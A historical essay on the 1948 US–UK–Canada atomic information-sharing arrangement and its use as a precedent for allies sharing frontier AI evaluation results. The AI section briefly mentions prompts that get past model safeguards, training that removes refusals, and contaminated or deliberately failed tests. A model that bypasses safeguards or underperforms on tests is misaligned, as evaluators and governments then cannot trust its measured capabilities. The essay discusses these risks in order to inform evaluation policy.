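# The 1948 US–UK–Canada atomic modus vivendi as a precedent for sharing frontier AI evaluation results

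## Background: wartime atomic sharing, the 1946 US law, and what an AI evaluation result contains

The modus vivendi of 7 January 1948 was an informal arrangement under which the United States, Britain and Canada exchanged atomic information on a short list of subjects. A modus vivendi is a provisional understanding between governments that falls short of a treaty. This one replaced most of the three countries' atomic agreements from the Second World War, and its drafters had to comply with an American law that had banned much of the wartime sharing.

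Governments now have a related problem with artificial intelligence. Public bodies in Britain and the United States test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Allies would like to see the findings, but some of the information that makes a finding useful to an ally would be just as useful to an attacker or a rival company. The atomic case is relevant because the three governments began with generous promises and then quarrelled over what those promises covered.

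### The Quebec Agreement, 1943

Britain was ahead at the start. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready before the war ended, though perhaps not with British resources alone. President Roosevelt proposed a coordinated effort that October, but the British hesitated. By 1943 the American programme, the Manhattan Project, was far larger than the British one, its managers were sharing less with Britain, and Churchill needed an agreement more than Roosevelt did.

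Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement on "Tube Alloys", the British cover name for atomic work, at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The full text is in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). In the first two clauses, each government promised never to use the weapon against the other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. On paper, this gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, and the two governments observed the formality. At the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Wilson reported that the British government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945).

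Under the third clause, neither government would pass any information about the project to third parties without the other's consent. This was a strict third-party rule, because it applied to information produced by either country and consultation alone would not satisfy it.

Under the fourth clause, the Americans would build the large plants and bear most of the cost, because the signatories thought it wasteful to build them on both sides of the Atlantic in wartime. In return, Churchill let the President set the terms on which Britain might enjoy any postwar industrial or commercial advantages, a considerable concession for a country that hoped to get power from the atom. He disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

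In the fifth clause, Roosevelt and Churchill set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, the minister C. D. Howe. Canada had not signed the agreement. Churchill had suggested Howe, and in a 1943 letter now in the Churchill Archives Centre he told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that Roosevelt had accepted the idea. The Committee was to agree the programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle any question about what the agreement meant.

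The same clause set rules for exchanging information, which varied with the person and the subject. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would share everything. Scientists in research and development would have "full and effective interchange", but only with people working on the same part of the field. Nobody had a general right to information about the design, construction and operation of large plants. The Committee had to approve each exchange arrangement for the plants, and these would be made ad hoc, as seemed necessary or desirable for finishing the project quickly. The plants were American and enormously expensive, and a country that knew how to build them had most of what it needed to make its own bombs. The plant rule was also tied to the goal of getting the weapon as soon as possible, which would no longer apply once the weapon existed.

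### Hyde Park and the promise of November 1945

The Quebec text did not say how long the sharing would last. Roosevelt and Churchill addressed this in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, where they initialled a brief note of their conversation, known as an aide-mémoire. They rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the project with a view to international control. They also agreed that "full collaboration" for "military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", which, taken literally, meant that neither country could end the partnership alone.

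Hardly anyone on the American side knew of this note, although its undertaking was of indefinite length. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible officials could not find an authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photostat, which a trusted officer had flown out to him, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The photostat is dated 18 September, which one of his secretaries corrected in the margin to the 19th.

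When the war ended, American officials told the British that the flow of information must stop until the governments made new arrangements. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister, went to Washington to try to restart it. On 15 November 1945 he, President Truman and Mackenzie King publicly proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to a newspaper report of that day in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, they would not share specialised information on practical applications until there were enforceable safeguards acceptable to all nations.

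The next day the three leaders, whose public position was to withhold practical information from other countries, signed a private memorandum on cooperating with each other. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a paper Arneson wrote as the State Department's special assistant for atomic energy, quotes its three points. The signatories wanted "full and effective cooperation" between their countries, agreed that the Combined Policy Committee should continue in a suitable form, and asked the Committee to recommend the arrangements.

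Officials began drafting at once. In December Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, told the Committee that the new document would completely replace the Quebec Agreement, including its clause on Britain's commercial rights, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* for that session. Under the American draft, Arneson writes, each country would receive the information its own programme needed.

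Two difficulties then stopped the work. The American members asked whether Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, under which states register their agreements with the UN, would force the three governments to disclose this one, and how disclosure would affect the UN talks on international control. Meanwhile, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium for research and for eventual industrial or military use. The Americans doubted whether it was wise to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. In April 1946 the British suggested simply recording the terms of cooperation in the Committee's minutes, the form the governments adopted in 1948. The Americans, with Canadian support, answered that this too would change the basis of cooperation and that they would have to report it.

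The Committee reached deadlock on 15 April 1946, and the dispute passed to the heads of government. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs, reproduces much of their exchange. Attlee wrote that "full and effective" cooperation had to mean full interchange of information and a fair division of the raw material. He argued that the engineering knowledge had accumulated in America only because the allies had agreed to put the plants there. Truman replied that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to supply designs or help build plants after the war, that the November wording was "very general", and that he would not have signed had anyone told him it carried such an obligation. He also did not want people to say that, the morning after calling for international control, he had agreed to equip another country with an atomic plant. According to Arneson,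 Truman took the disputed words to cover only basic scientific information.

Attlee's answer of 7 June was long and rather aggrieved. He wrote that Britain had put its atomic knowledge into the American effort and turned its own scientists to radar and jet propulsion, trusting that the results would be freely available. He argued that the Quebec Agreement had not ruled out exchange on large plants, and that British negotiators had said openly that their programme would include them. He complained that the Americans were content to keep cooperating over raw materials but would not share information.

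Each man's reading had some support. Truman was right that the Quebec agreement entitled the British only to plant information that the Committee approved, and only for wartime purposes. Attlee overstated the agreement when he spoke of a "complete" exchange, which it had promised only for Committee members and their advisers. But Truman's narrow reading of the November memorandum is hard to reconcile with an American draft that tied exchange to the needs of each country's programme, and even harder to reconcile with what Roosevelt had initialled at Hyde Park. The phrase the three leaders signed probably had no settled meaning, because nobody had written down which subjects it covered.

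Canada declined to side with either Britain or the United States on what the phrase meant. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) reported that Attlee had urged Mackenzie King to take a strong line on it and that King had refused. A Canadian diplomat instead wrote that Canada had always given the Americans full information about its own work, and that a US official was stationed permanently at Chalk River, the Canadian reactor site. Acheson considered the letter "a method of escaping from the predicament" of having to interpret the phrase.

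### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Truman did not answer Attlee's June cable at once, because Congress was about to decide the matter. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill on the domestic control of atomic energy in December 1945, and the resulting Act is often called the McMahon Act. Under his first version, basic scientific information "may be freely disseminated", according to a history from Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the head of the Manhattan Project told senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information to Soviet agents. Legislators dropped the provision and retitled the section on information "Control of Information". Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

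The operative text is section 10, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). Congress ordered that "there shall be no exchange of information with other nations" on the industrial use of atomic energy until it declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards were in place. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with all data on producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and on using it to generate power. Because the definition covered all such data, it included facts that British scientists had contributed, once those facts were in American files.

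Anyone who disclosed restricted data "with intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison. If the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Congress made no exception for allies, so disclosure to Britain carried the same penalties as disclosure to the Soviet Union. The Act also barred the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over from the Manhattan Project, from distributing fissionable material to any foreign government.

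Under section 8, an international agreement could override these rules only if it was a treaty that the Senate had approved or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". The Quebec Agreement, the Hyde Park aide-mémoire and the November memorandum were secret executive documents that predated the Act, so none of them qualified.

The 1946 law still left some room for sharing information. Congress told the Commission to encourage the free interchange of scientific ideas, and it excluded from restricted data anything the Commission decided "may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security". In section 1, Congress also described atomic energy as a field of "unknown factors" in which any law would need revision, and it did loosen the rules in the 1950s. In 1946, however, an American engineer could not lawfully help a British colleague with a plutonium plant.

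The members of Congress who voted for the McMahon Act had not seen the Quebec Agreement, which recorded Roosevelt's promises to Britain. The Senate had no copy, and the British government published the text only in 1954, as a command paper listed in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943). McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." He may have been too generous to Congress, which the spy scandal had frightened. Senators would have learned from the agreement not only of Britain's claim to information but also that a foreign government could veto the use of the American bomb. They seem at least as likely to have reacted with anger as with generosity. Truman did know of the British claims, and he signed the bill expecting that it would "seriously hamper" cooperation.

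In January 1947 Attlee and a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The British had announced their plutonium reactors months before Congress voted, with military use already in mind, so the decision was not simply a consequence of the Act, as historians often present it, though the Act surely strengthened the argument for it. The cut-off slowed the British programme and made the people running it more resentful, but did not stop their work. A 1947 State Department record describes a British request for help with specific technical obstacles that might delay particular operations by six months or more. The American reply would depend on what the Commission thought the law allowed.

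### What an AI evaluation result contains

The 1946 quarrel was over the word "information", which covered anything from published physics to the drawings of a plutonium plant. People now use the word "result" about as loosely when discussing AI tests.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies run these tests on their own models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also run them. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside Britain's technology ministry. CAISI, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce.

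Suppose testers want to know whether a new model can break into a company's network. They build a practice network of twenty machines with known flaws, connect the model so it can run commands, and let it try fifty times. At the end they have several different things.

The headline judgement might be one sentence, such as "The model can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help." A minister can act on that by warning hospitals or asking the developer to delay release. An attacker learns no technique from it but does learn that the attempt is worth making, and a competitor learns that the ability is within reach. Similarly, every government learned from Hiroshima in 1945 that a bomb would work.

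The judgement is based on scores, which cover how many of the fifty attempts succeeded, how far the others got, how long the attempts took, what they cost, and how human experts did on the same network. An ally can use these scores to check whether the judgement is fair. Before the model is released, the scores are also commercial secrets because they show how good an unannounced product is.

The test tasks are the practice network itself, with its planted flaws and marking scheme. In biology they would be questions and model answers. An ally who has them can repeat the test on other models. But the test becomes unreliable if the tasks leak. If they end up in a developer's training data, the next model may pass from memory, and a developer who wanted a reassuring result could train the model to fail. A good set of biology questions has the further drawback that it may show readers where amateurs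 usually go wrong.

Another layer is elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails when asked to attack a network may succeed with better software around it, more time, or extra training that stops it refusing. Two competent institutes can therefore test the same model and report different scores, and neither can explain the gap without comparing methods. An attacker with the method could try to reproduce the performance, and a rival company could use it to improve its own product. Of all the layers, elicitation is the closest to the engineering know-how that Attlee wanted and Truman refused.

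The transcripts record everything the model did, including its wrong turns and any attack code that worked. Testers may also discover weaknesses, such as an unpatched flaw in real software or a prompt that reliably gets past the model's safeguards. A software maker needs these details to fix the flaw, but until it does, anyone else who has them can exploit it. The order in which people learn of a weakness can therefore matter as much as who eventually learns of it.

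The last layer is access to the model itself, which lets an ally investigate questions the first testers never thought of and reproduce every other layer. The developer can cut off access if the model runs on its own computers. But an ally that has a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can keep running the model and make more copies. In 1946 the American government owned the plant designs, and Truman could share or withhold them within the law. A frontier model usually belongs to a company, whose agreement with the testers may limit what they can tell others, including an allied government.

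## The bargain of January 1948: uranium and a lost veto in return for limited information

Attlee's quarrel with Truman left Britain without American plant information, but Britain still had uranium. In July 1946 the two governments had agreed, as a stopgap, to split newly available ore equally. Britain stockpiled much of its half because its programme was only beginning. The American programme, Arneson records, was not getting all the ore it needed, so by late 1947 the United States had a strong reason to reopen the talks.

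### Ore, Congress and the Marshall Plan

In September 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed its ore estimates to 1952. The totals looked comfortable only because they included ore already in Britain, ore due to go there, and some South African ore that had no purchase contract and no perfected extraction process. According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, an official history of the Commission, the American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity without the British ore.

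Members of Congress had begun to learn about this in May, when Commission officials told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that half the ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain. A week later Acheson told the committee about Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. The committee's chairman, Bourke Hickenlooper, and Arthur Vandenberg, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, were outraged. The two Republican senators urged the administration to make Britain give up its Congo ore in return for financial help.

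The administration did not want to trade aid for atomic materials. It was preparing the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe, and Congress would have to vote the money. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947) record George Kennan, the department's head of policy planning, warning of the severest criticism if people learned that Washington was making such a bargain. The secretaries agreed to keep the two matters apart. The department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record a more practical objection from Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State. He told colleagues in November that no British government could give up such an asset for a sum that would do little to ease its financial crisis.

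Vandenberg was more persistent. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal met him that month with Lovett and Hickenlooper. According to a note added to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Vandenberg liked Lovett's plan for the negotiations, but would feel "constrained to propose conditions" on long-term aid to England if Lovett did not achieve its aims.

Aid was never a term of the bargain, but the British knew that Congress might make it one. State Department minutes show that when Lovett opened the talks on 10 December, he told the British and Canadians that the Americans had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the debate on European recovery. He had already asked Secretary of State Marshall to explain this to Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, and the American ambassador in London also raised it with Bevin. The Americans meant this as a reason for haste, and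 their wish to separate aid from uranium seems sincere. But the British government badly needed dollars and could hardly have missed the implication that aid might depend on a uranium agreement.

### What the three governments wanted

Lovett set out the American objectives to the Joint Committee on 21 January 1948, two weeks after the bargain. The text survives as a draft, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948). The United States had wanted to end secret wartime agreements that placed "unwarranted restraints" on it and to remove the misunderstandings among the three countries. It had also wanted a better share of the available ore, which meant reducing the stockpile in Britain and moving most of it elsewhere, and more uranium over the next few years, until new techniques made it less dependent on imports.

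In December, Lovett sent Marshall four aims to use with Bevin in London. *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (1947) lists them as clearing up misunderstandings, settling the wartime agreements, redistributing uranium, and exploring a "mutually advantageous interchange of information". Lovett's list for Congress left out the last aim and included two items on uranium.

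Britain mainly wanted information, along with some recognition of its programme. Roger Makins, the British diplomat who dealt with uranium supply in Washington, told Acheson this early in 1947. He said he would ideally like each country to send people to see everything the other was doing, but he accepted that American law forbade it. Failing that, he wanted answers to twelve or fourteen specific technical problems, most of which he thought had arisen at the Canadian reactor site. He also suggested that the Americans could get around the law by handing over whatever they had known before the 1946 Act, or by treating the bomb as part of the ordinary exchange of military information. Acheson saw no legal basis for the first suggestion and expected the second to lead back to the same difficulties, according to his *Memorandum of Conversation*. Makins also asked the Americans to give the British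 programme their blessing "if possible", because people in London thought the Americans were cool or even hostile to it.

By November the British appeared to be asking for less. At a declassification conference in Washington, Commission officials discreetly asked British and Canadian scientists what they needed, and found the answers moderate. The scientists seemed most interested in health and safety. The British were certainly still working towards a bomb, so perhaps they had learned to ask only for what the law might allow.

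The Canadians had less to trade and asked for less. They needed uranium metal for their reactor and had an obvious interest in an end to the quarrel between the Americans and the British. Lovett told the Joint Committee that they had sat on the British side of the table like "scrupulous members of the British Commonwealth", while also speaking up for the American case in London.

The American side disagreed about how much information to offer. The State Department was willing to ask Congress to change the law. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, had recently come through a hard confirmation fight and thought that reopening the Act would put civilian control of atomic energy at risk. His staff drafted a negotiating paper that left information out altogether. Edmund Gullion, a State Department official and the American secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, objected that the paper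 gave the British no reason to keep talking, let alone give up their stockpile. Lilienthal did not want to give the negotiators a "blank check". They compromised by accepting that some exchange would serve American security and leaving its extent to the talks.

The State Department also agreed not to offer information expressly in return for uranium. Everybody understood that the British expected information in exchange, but the Americans did not put this in writing, and it does not appear in the final documents.

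### The uranium settlement

A small group settled the list of subjects for exchange in two days, but uranium took almost four weeks. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947), the American ambassador reported that Makins had warned him London would find it very difficult to accept any proposal implying that Britain was not a safe place to keep uranium. National pride was a factor. When two senior ministers said in 1946 that the country could not afford a uranium enrichment plant, Bevin said, according to a British Academy chronology, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it."

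According to Lovett, the British delegation arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of the stockpile. It also had authority to discuss only the 1948 ore. The Americans asked for all the ore expected in 1948 and 1949, plus a good part of the British stock, and proposed that each country end up with reserves that would last equally long. They argued that nobody in the West could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. The calculations became so complicated that Makins and his colleague Gordon Munro went home to explain them in person rather than by cable, and the British government gave way.

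It is hard to tell from American records whether the security argument or the fear of Congress influenced the British Cabinet more. Lovett credited the security argument, as a negotiator would be expected to.

The settlement is in Annex B to the Committee's minutes of 7 January, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*. All the Congo's output for 1948 and 1949 would go to the United States. If that was not enough for the American "minimum program", the difference would come from unprocessed ore in Britain that the governments had not yet allocated. The annex defined what each country needed, in tons:

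| | United States | Britain, to the end of 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly requirement | 2,547 in 1948 and again in 1949 | none given |
| First load of uranium for new reactors | 370 a year, for one reactor each year (part of the 2,547) | 600, for two reactors |
| Stock moving through the plants | 2,800 | 770 |
| Reserve | 2,547 during 1948, falling to 2,176 by the end of 1949 | 660 |

The American reserve began as a full year's supply. By the end of 1949 it would be a year's supply without the load for a new reactor. The British requirement came to 2,030 tons. Lovett put the British stockpile at about 3,200 tons. If all of that counted towards the requirement, about 1,170 tons were spare, enough for between five and six months of American consumption.

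Britain did not have to ship all the ore to the United States at once. At the end of each quarter the Committee would receive a balance of the stocks, counting shipments already at sea. If the American reserve was below the agreed minimum, an equal amount of ore in Britain would be earmarked to cover the deficit. For example, if the reserve stood at 2,300 tons at the end of March 1948, it would be 247 tons short, and the British would set aside that amount but keep it in Britain. At the end of September the Committee would review the position, including the shipments due in the last quarter, and either send the earmarked ore or release it. An emergency shipment would go immediately only if American stocks fell below seven months' supply before then.

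This was a sensible way to make the concession easier to accept, because Britain gave up ore only when the figures showed that the Americans needed it, and nobody had to concede that ore was unsafe in Britain. Lovett described the terms to Congress a little more favourably, saying that any idle stock above Britain's minimum needs would fall to "a small fraction of its present size". The annex did not promise this. The stock would fall because the Americans expected to be short of ore and because the British programme would be using it up while the Congo ore went elsewhere. The terms were still close to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1947 recommendation that Britain, if it must have an atomic programme, should import only what it consumed and keep the smallest prudent reserve. Hickenlooper would have preferred Britain to have no uranium at all, in case it bartered or surrendered it in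 a crisis, though he agreed that the danger was small.

Canada would receive American uranium metal equivalent to no more than 20 tons of oxide a year.

Any of the three governments could ask for an immediate review if unallocated ore looked likely to fall short of the agreed programmes or proved well above the estimates, if there was a state of emergency, or if a change of circumstances substantially altered "the relationships established at this time" by the Committee. The last trigger was vague, but it may have been the most useful to Britain, because nothing else in the documents connected the ore with the information. A British negotiator whose scientists had stopped receiving answers could at least have argued that the relationship had changed. Even so, Britain could only ask for a review, and it had no stated right to stop supplying the ore.

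### Statements in the minutes instead of a treaty

The Combined Policy Committee met at Blair House in Washington on 7 January 1948. Lovett, in the chair, said he was authorised to state that the US government intended to proceed on the basis of the modus vivendi before the Committee. Lord Inverchapel, the British ambassador, and Hume Wrong, the Canadian ambassador, said the same for their governments. Lovett then had the three statements recorded in the minutes, with the text of the modus vivendi attached. Three officials standing in for the Committee's secretaries are named at the foot of the minutes, and the heads of government did not sign anything.

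Lovett told the Joint Committee that his legal advisers regarded a modus vivendi as an informal, interim arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. It would serve until the governments concluded a permanent agreement, in this case a convention on the international control of atomic energy. "This device seems to suit our book," he said, because it put everything in one package without being a treaty and was not one of the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war.

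According to the Department of Energy history, the Committee decided in December to put the documents in its minutes so that it would not have to register them with the United Nations. The Americans had refused much the same proposal from the British in April 1946. The registration rule had not changed since then, but the Americans now needed ore. They also expected little from the UN talks, which publicity might once have harmed.

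Publicity could still have done military harm. In March 1948 Marshall refused a Belgian request to publish the wartime uranium agreements, partly because outsiders might work out American bomb production from the size and timing of ore shipments. Debating a treaty in the Senate would have carried a similar risk.

Lovett had some reason to contrast his arrangement with Roosevelt's. The White House, the Joint Chiefs, the Commission and the relevant members of Congress all knew the American position, and he and Gullion had shown Vandenberg and Hickenlooper the documents on the morning of the meeting. But he did not fully trust Congress with the paper. According to a note in his draft testimony, he hoped he would not have to give each member a copy.

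Because the arrangement was recorded in the minutes of a committee, it could not override the 1946 Act, and the three governments could share only what the law already permitted. They also set no term for the arrangement and no procedure for leaving it. Gullion had suggested the name "modus vivendi". His British and Canadian colleagues disliked it because diplomats mostly used the phrase for adversaries whom circumstances forced to get along, though Gullion privately thought that description was about right.

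### What the governments kept and what Britain gave up

In paragraph 1 the governments declared all atomic agreements between any of them "null and of no effect", with four exceptions: a wartime memorandum on patents, the 1944 agreement on buying uranium jointly, an exchange of letters about Brazil, and the public declaration of 15 November 1945. The cancelled agreements included the Quebec Agreement, the Hyde Park note and the private memorandum of 16 November 1945. The three governments thus kept their public promise to withhold practical information from the rest of the world, but cancelled the promise of "full and effective cooperation" that their leaders had signed in the private memorandum.

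The same sentence ended Britain's right of consent over the use of the bomb, without mentioning it. An attempt after the war to reduce this to a right of consultation had failed. Vandenberg had made it plain that he would not accept any arrangement that required the United States to consult anyone. Nothing replaced the British right, and the Committee's new duties did not include discussing the use of the weapon.

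Lovett had told the senators that the British wanted the veto because Britain would be exposed to reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in a European war. That danger was growing, and the Joint Chiefs thought Britain too exposed to attack for atomic plants to be built there. Britain was giving up its only formal say in a decision that might bring an attack on its own cities.

The veto was probably worth less than it looked. American officials admitted that the wartime agreements had been valid, but had never accepted that they still bound the United States in peacetime. A president facing a war might well have ignored a dead predecessor's secret promise, and once the senators knew of it, Britain could not have insisted on it without risking American aid. Makins had told Acheson almost a year earlier that he saw no reason to keep the old agreements if the rest of a settlement was satisfactory.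 Britain gave up a claim that it might not have been able to enforce, but it got surprisingly little in writing in return, given how badly the United States wanted to be rid of that claim.

Britain did gain from the agreement, which ended the American veto over the use of any future British bomb and the president's power over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy. But the Americans had been willing to drop the commercial restriction since 1945, so that was not much of a concession.

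Under paragraphs 2 to 4, the Committee would continue with the same balance of members. It would allocate raw materials, consider general questions of cooperation and supervise the joint buying organisation, which kept its role but was renamed from the Combined Development Trust to the Combined Development Agency. The new text did not renew the Committee's wartime power to settle disputes over interpretation. Canada was now a full party to the arrangement.

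Under paragraph 5, each government would use "every effort" to gain control of the uranium and thorium on its own territory, as far as its constitution and laws allowed. Britain would also encourage other Commonwealth governments to produce as much of these materials as possible and to make as much as possible available to the three partners. The Americans cared about this because they expected South Africa to become the main source of ore, and Britain had influence there.

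Paragraphs 6 and 7 covered the sharing and protection of information. In paragraph 8 the governments reaffirmed their 1945 policy on international control and agreed to reconsider their relationship if a plan with proper safeguards took full effect. The lawyers called the arrangement temporary because of this agreement to reconsider. No such plan took effect, and the arrangement was still in force when Arneson described it years later.

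### Lovett's boast and the ambassador's hope

Lovett told the Joint Committee that the plan for exchanging information was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that "We stand to learn more than we give." At Blair House two weeks earlier, Inverchapel had spoken of a new and hopeful chapter and recalled Forrestal's remark in December that the British and Canadians were partners. He said Britain expected the partnership to "develop and extend rapidly", and he believed Britain would have more to contribute as its programme grew.

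Both men were tailoring their words to an audience. Hickenlooper had complained in November that the plan smacked of an alliance, and the Act required Lovett to present any exchange as a benefit to American security. Lovett was also partly right. Vannevar Bush, who ran military research, believed that the British had made scientific advances the Americans needed to know about. And because the law excluded production know-how, where the American lead was greatest, the exchange in the remaining fields would be more even than the relative size of the two programmes suggested. But Lovett was making a forecast and had no results yet to support it.

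Inverchapel's hope also had some basis. Lovett had said in December that the talks should not be a "one-time affair", and he and Lilienthal had presented the list of subjects as only a beginning. But the British could not hold the Americans to any of this. The bargain set out Britain's side in tons, with dates and a quarterly check, but the American side only as a list of subjects. On the day of the meeting, the Commission recorded its understanding that each subject would need further approval. Lewis Strauss, the commissioner most uneasy about working with the British, had wanted that protection.

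Arneson's later account supports Lovett on the ore. The United States consistently obtained most of the uranium, and British stocks fell to what the programme currently needed. Contrary to Inverchapel's hopes, the Americans were more restrictive with information than Britain would have liked. Britain's best protection turned out to be the uranium agreement's short term. It covered only two years, and by May 1949 American officials were planning new negotiations because it was about to expire, according to the State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949).

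## How the 1948 exchange was designed: listed subjects, scientific advisers and national limits

Paragraph 6 of the modus vivendi was the basis for the list of subjects, which was all that Britain got in writing on information. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948* (1976) contains the full text. In that paragraph, the three governments recognised that they would all gain from cooperating in certain "areas of information and experience". They would do so in whichever areas the Combined Policy Committee agreed from time to time, as far as each country's laws allowed.

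Under the November 1945 promise of "full and effective cooperation", Attlee could ask for anything, and Truman would have to explain a refusal. From January 1948, a British official first had to show that his question fell within an area of cooperation, meaning a subject on the Committee's list. The word "experience" helped the British, because an engineer who has run a reactor knows a good deal that nobody has written down. Lilienthal had used the same word on 10 December, when, according to State Department minutes, he offered to discuss areas of experience as well as of information.

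The reference to national law mattered mainly because of the US ban on exchange in the 1946 Act. Acheson had described the ban to the Committee in February 1947, according to State Department minutes of the meeting, so the British and Canadians knew what they were accepting.

### The nine areas

Lovett wanted people with technical knowledge to draw up the list. The American members of the group were Vannevar Bush and James Fisk, the Commission's director of research. The British advisers due in Washington the next day included John Cockcroft, who ran the atomic research establishment at Harwell, and Canada named C. J. Mackenzie, president of its National Research Council. When Bush asked for examples of what they were supposed to discuss, Lilienthal suggested radiological safety procedures and chemical extraction processes. It is unclear from the minutes whether he meant extracting uranium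 from ore or plutonium from used reactor fuel, which was far more sensitive.

The Committee asked for likely possibilities rather than a complete list, and assumed that more would turn up as the science advanced. The group reported on 12 December, and the Committee put the report into effect on 7 January at the Canadian ambassador's suggestion. The State Department later printed the report in its volume of documents for 1947.

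The exchange covered nine areas. Area 5 was the detection of a distant nuclear explosion. Area 8, according to a note to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948), was the design of natural-uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not ...". Sir Oliver Franks, the new British ambassador, mentioned another area, isotopes, in July 1948. The report also had an appendix of topics that the three countries proposed to declassify immediately.

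A shorter list, which Britain drew up for the Commonwealth and attached to the January minutes as Annex C, gives some idea of the rest. It includes health and safety, methods of surveying for ore, ore treatment and research reactors. Britain probably made it by cutting down the list of nine, since it has gaps. One entry covers experience with "the following reactors" but lists only one, and the lettering jumps from (b) to (d).

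Detection was an easy subject to agree on. All three governments wanted to know when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and they could learn more from recording stations in several parts of the world than from stations in one. A country could learn to run such a station without learning how to build a weapon. Interpreting the evidence was harder to separate from weapons knowledge, because scientists can learn more from the debris of another country's bomb if they know what their own bombs leave behind.

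Area 8 needed more careful wording because a reactor that runs on natural, unenriched uranium produces heat and also turns some of the uranium into plutonium. The American wartime reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were built to make plutonium and discarded the heat. The drafters limited the area to reactors whose power "is not wasted", which offered the British help with generating power while keeping back the Hanford designs. The phrase also avoided the word "industrial", which may have helped because the 1946 Act made exchange on industrial uses of atomic energy illegal.

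The drafters had separated power from weapons, but much of the engineering was the same. A power reactor also makes plutonium, so someone who learned how to cool one, or how to stop its fuel from corroding, had learned something useful for making bombs.

The wording also did not remove the legal difficulty, because the Atomic Energy Act's definition of restricted data included data on using fissionable material to produce power. Lovett told Congress that the test for any exchange would be how far it promoted American national security "in the terms of the Atomic Energy Act". That was a generous reading of a law with no exception for allies. The test left almost every decision to the Commission, since whether a technical fact could be shared could depend on what the Commission thought Britain would do with it.

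Bomb design was the most important omission. Makins suggested that it could be treated as ordinary military information, but nothing came of this. Lovett later said that Britain's production of plutonium had not come up in the talks, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948). He added that his side had never assumed the British would not make weapons.

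The Americans had allowed for a British bomb when they divided the uranium. Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, told the same meeting that the estimate of British needs used to set the allocations was meant to cover the whole British programme. Britain could therefore keep ore for bombs even though it could not request information on how to make them.

### From a listed area to an answered question

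Listing a subject did not automatically lead to an exchange of documents. At Blair House on 7 January, Inverchapel proposed a standing sub-group of scientific advisers, one from each country, to carry out the technical report, look for other promising areas, and make recommendations to the Committee as cooperation developed.

Lilienthal cautioned that the subjects on the list were "necessarily rather widely defined" and that each contained separate topics, which the governments would have to consider in light of their own laws. He said the American adviser could not have full discretion. Makins replied that everyone understood this, and that each adviser would follow the instructions of his national authority, which for the American would no doubt be the Commission. The sub-group would go to the Committee only if its members disagreed, had difficulty making the cooperation work, or wanted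 authority to add a new area.

Suppose a Harwell engineer designing a power reactor wanted to know how uranium rods change shape after months of use. His superiors would first decide whether the question belonged to Area 8. The British adviser would then put it to his American colleague, who would ask the Commission for instructions. The Commission would allow an answer only if it was satisfied that the law permitted one, that answering would serve American security, and that the topic was really about power and not plutonium.

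Lovett told Congress that the American advisers, Bush and Fisk, would be responsible to the Commission, the Defense Establishment and the American side of the Committee. Responsibility for the subjects was also divided. All three governments wanted detection (Area 5) on the list, and the Defense Establishment was responsible for it. Six months later, in July 1948, the department had still not begun work on it, though nobody had refused to, and Donald Carpenter, Forrestal's deputy for atomic matters, had to apologise to the British and Canadians.

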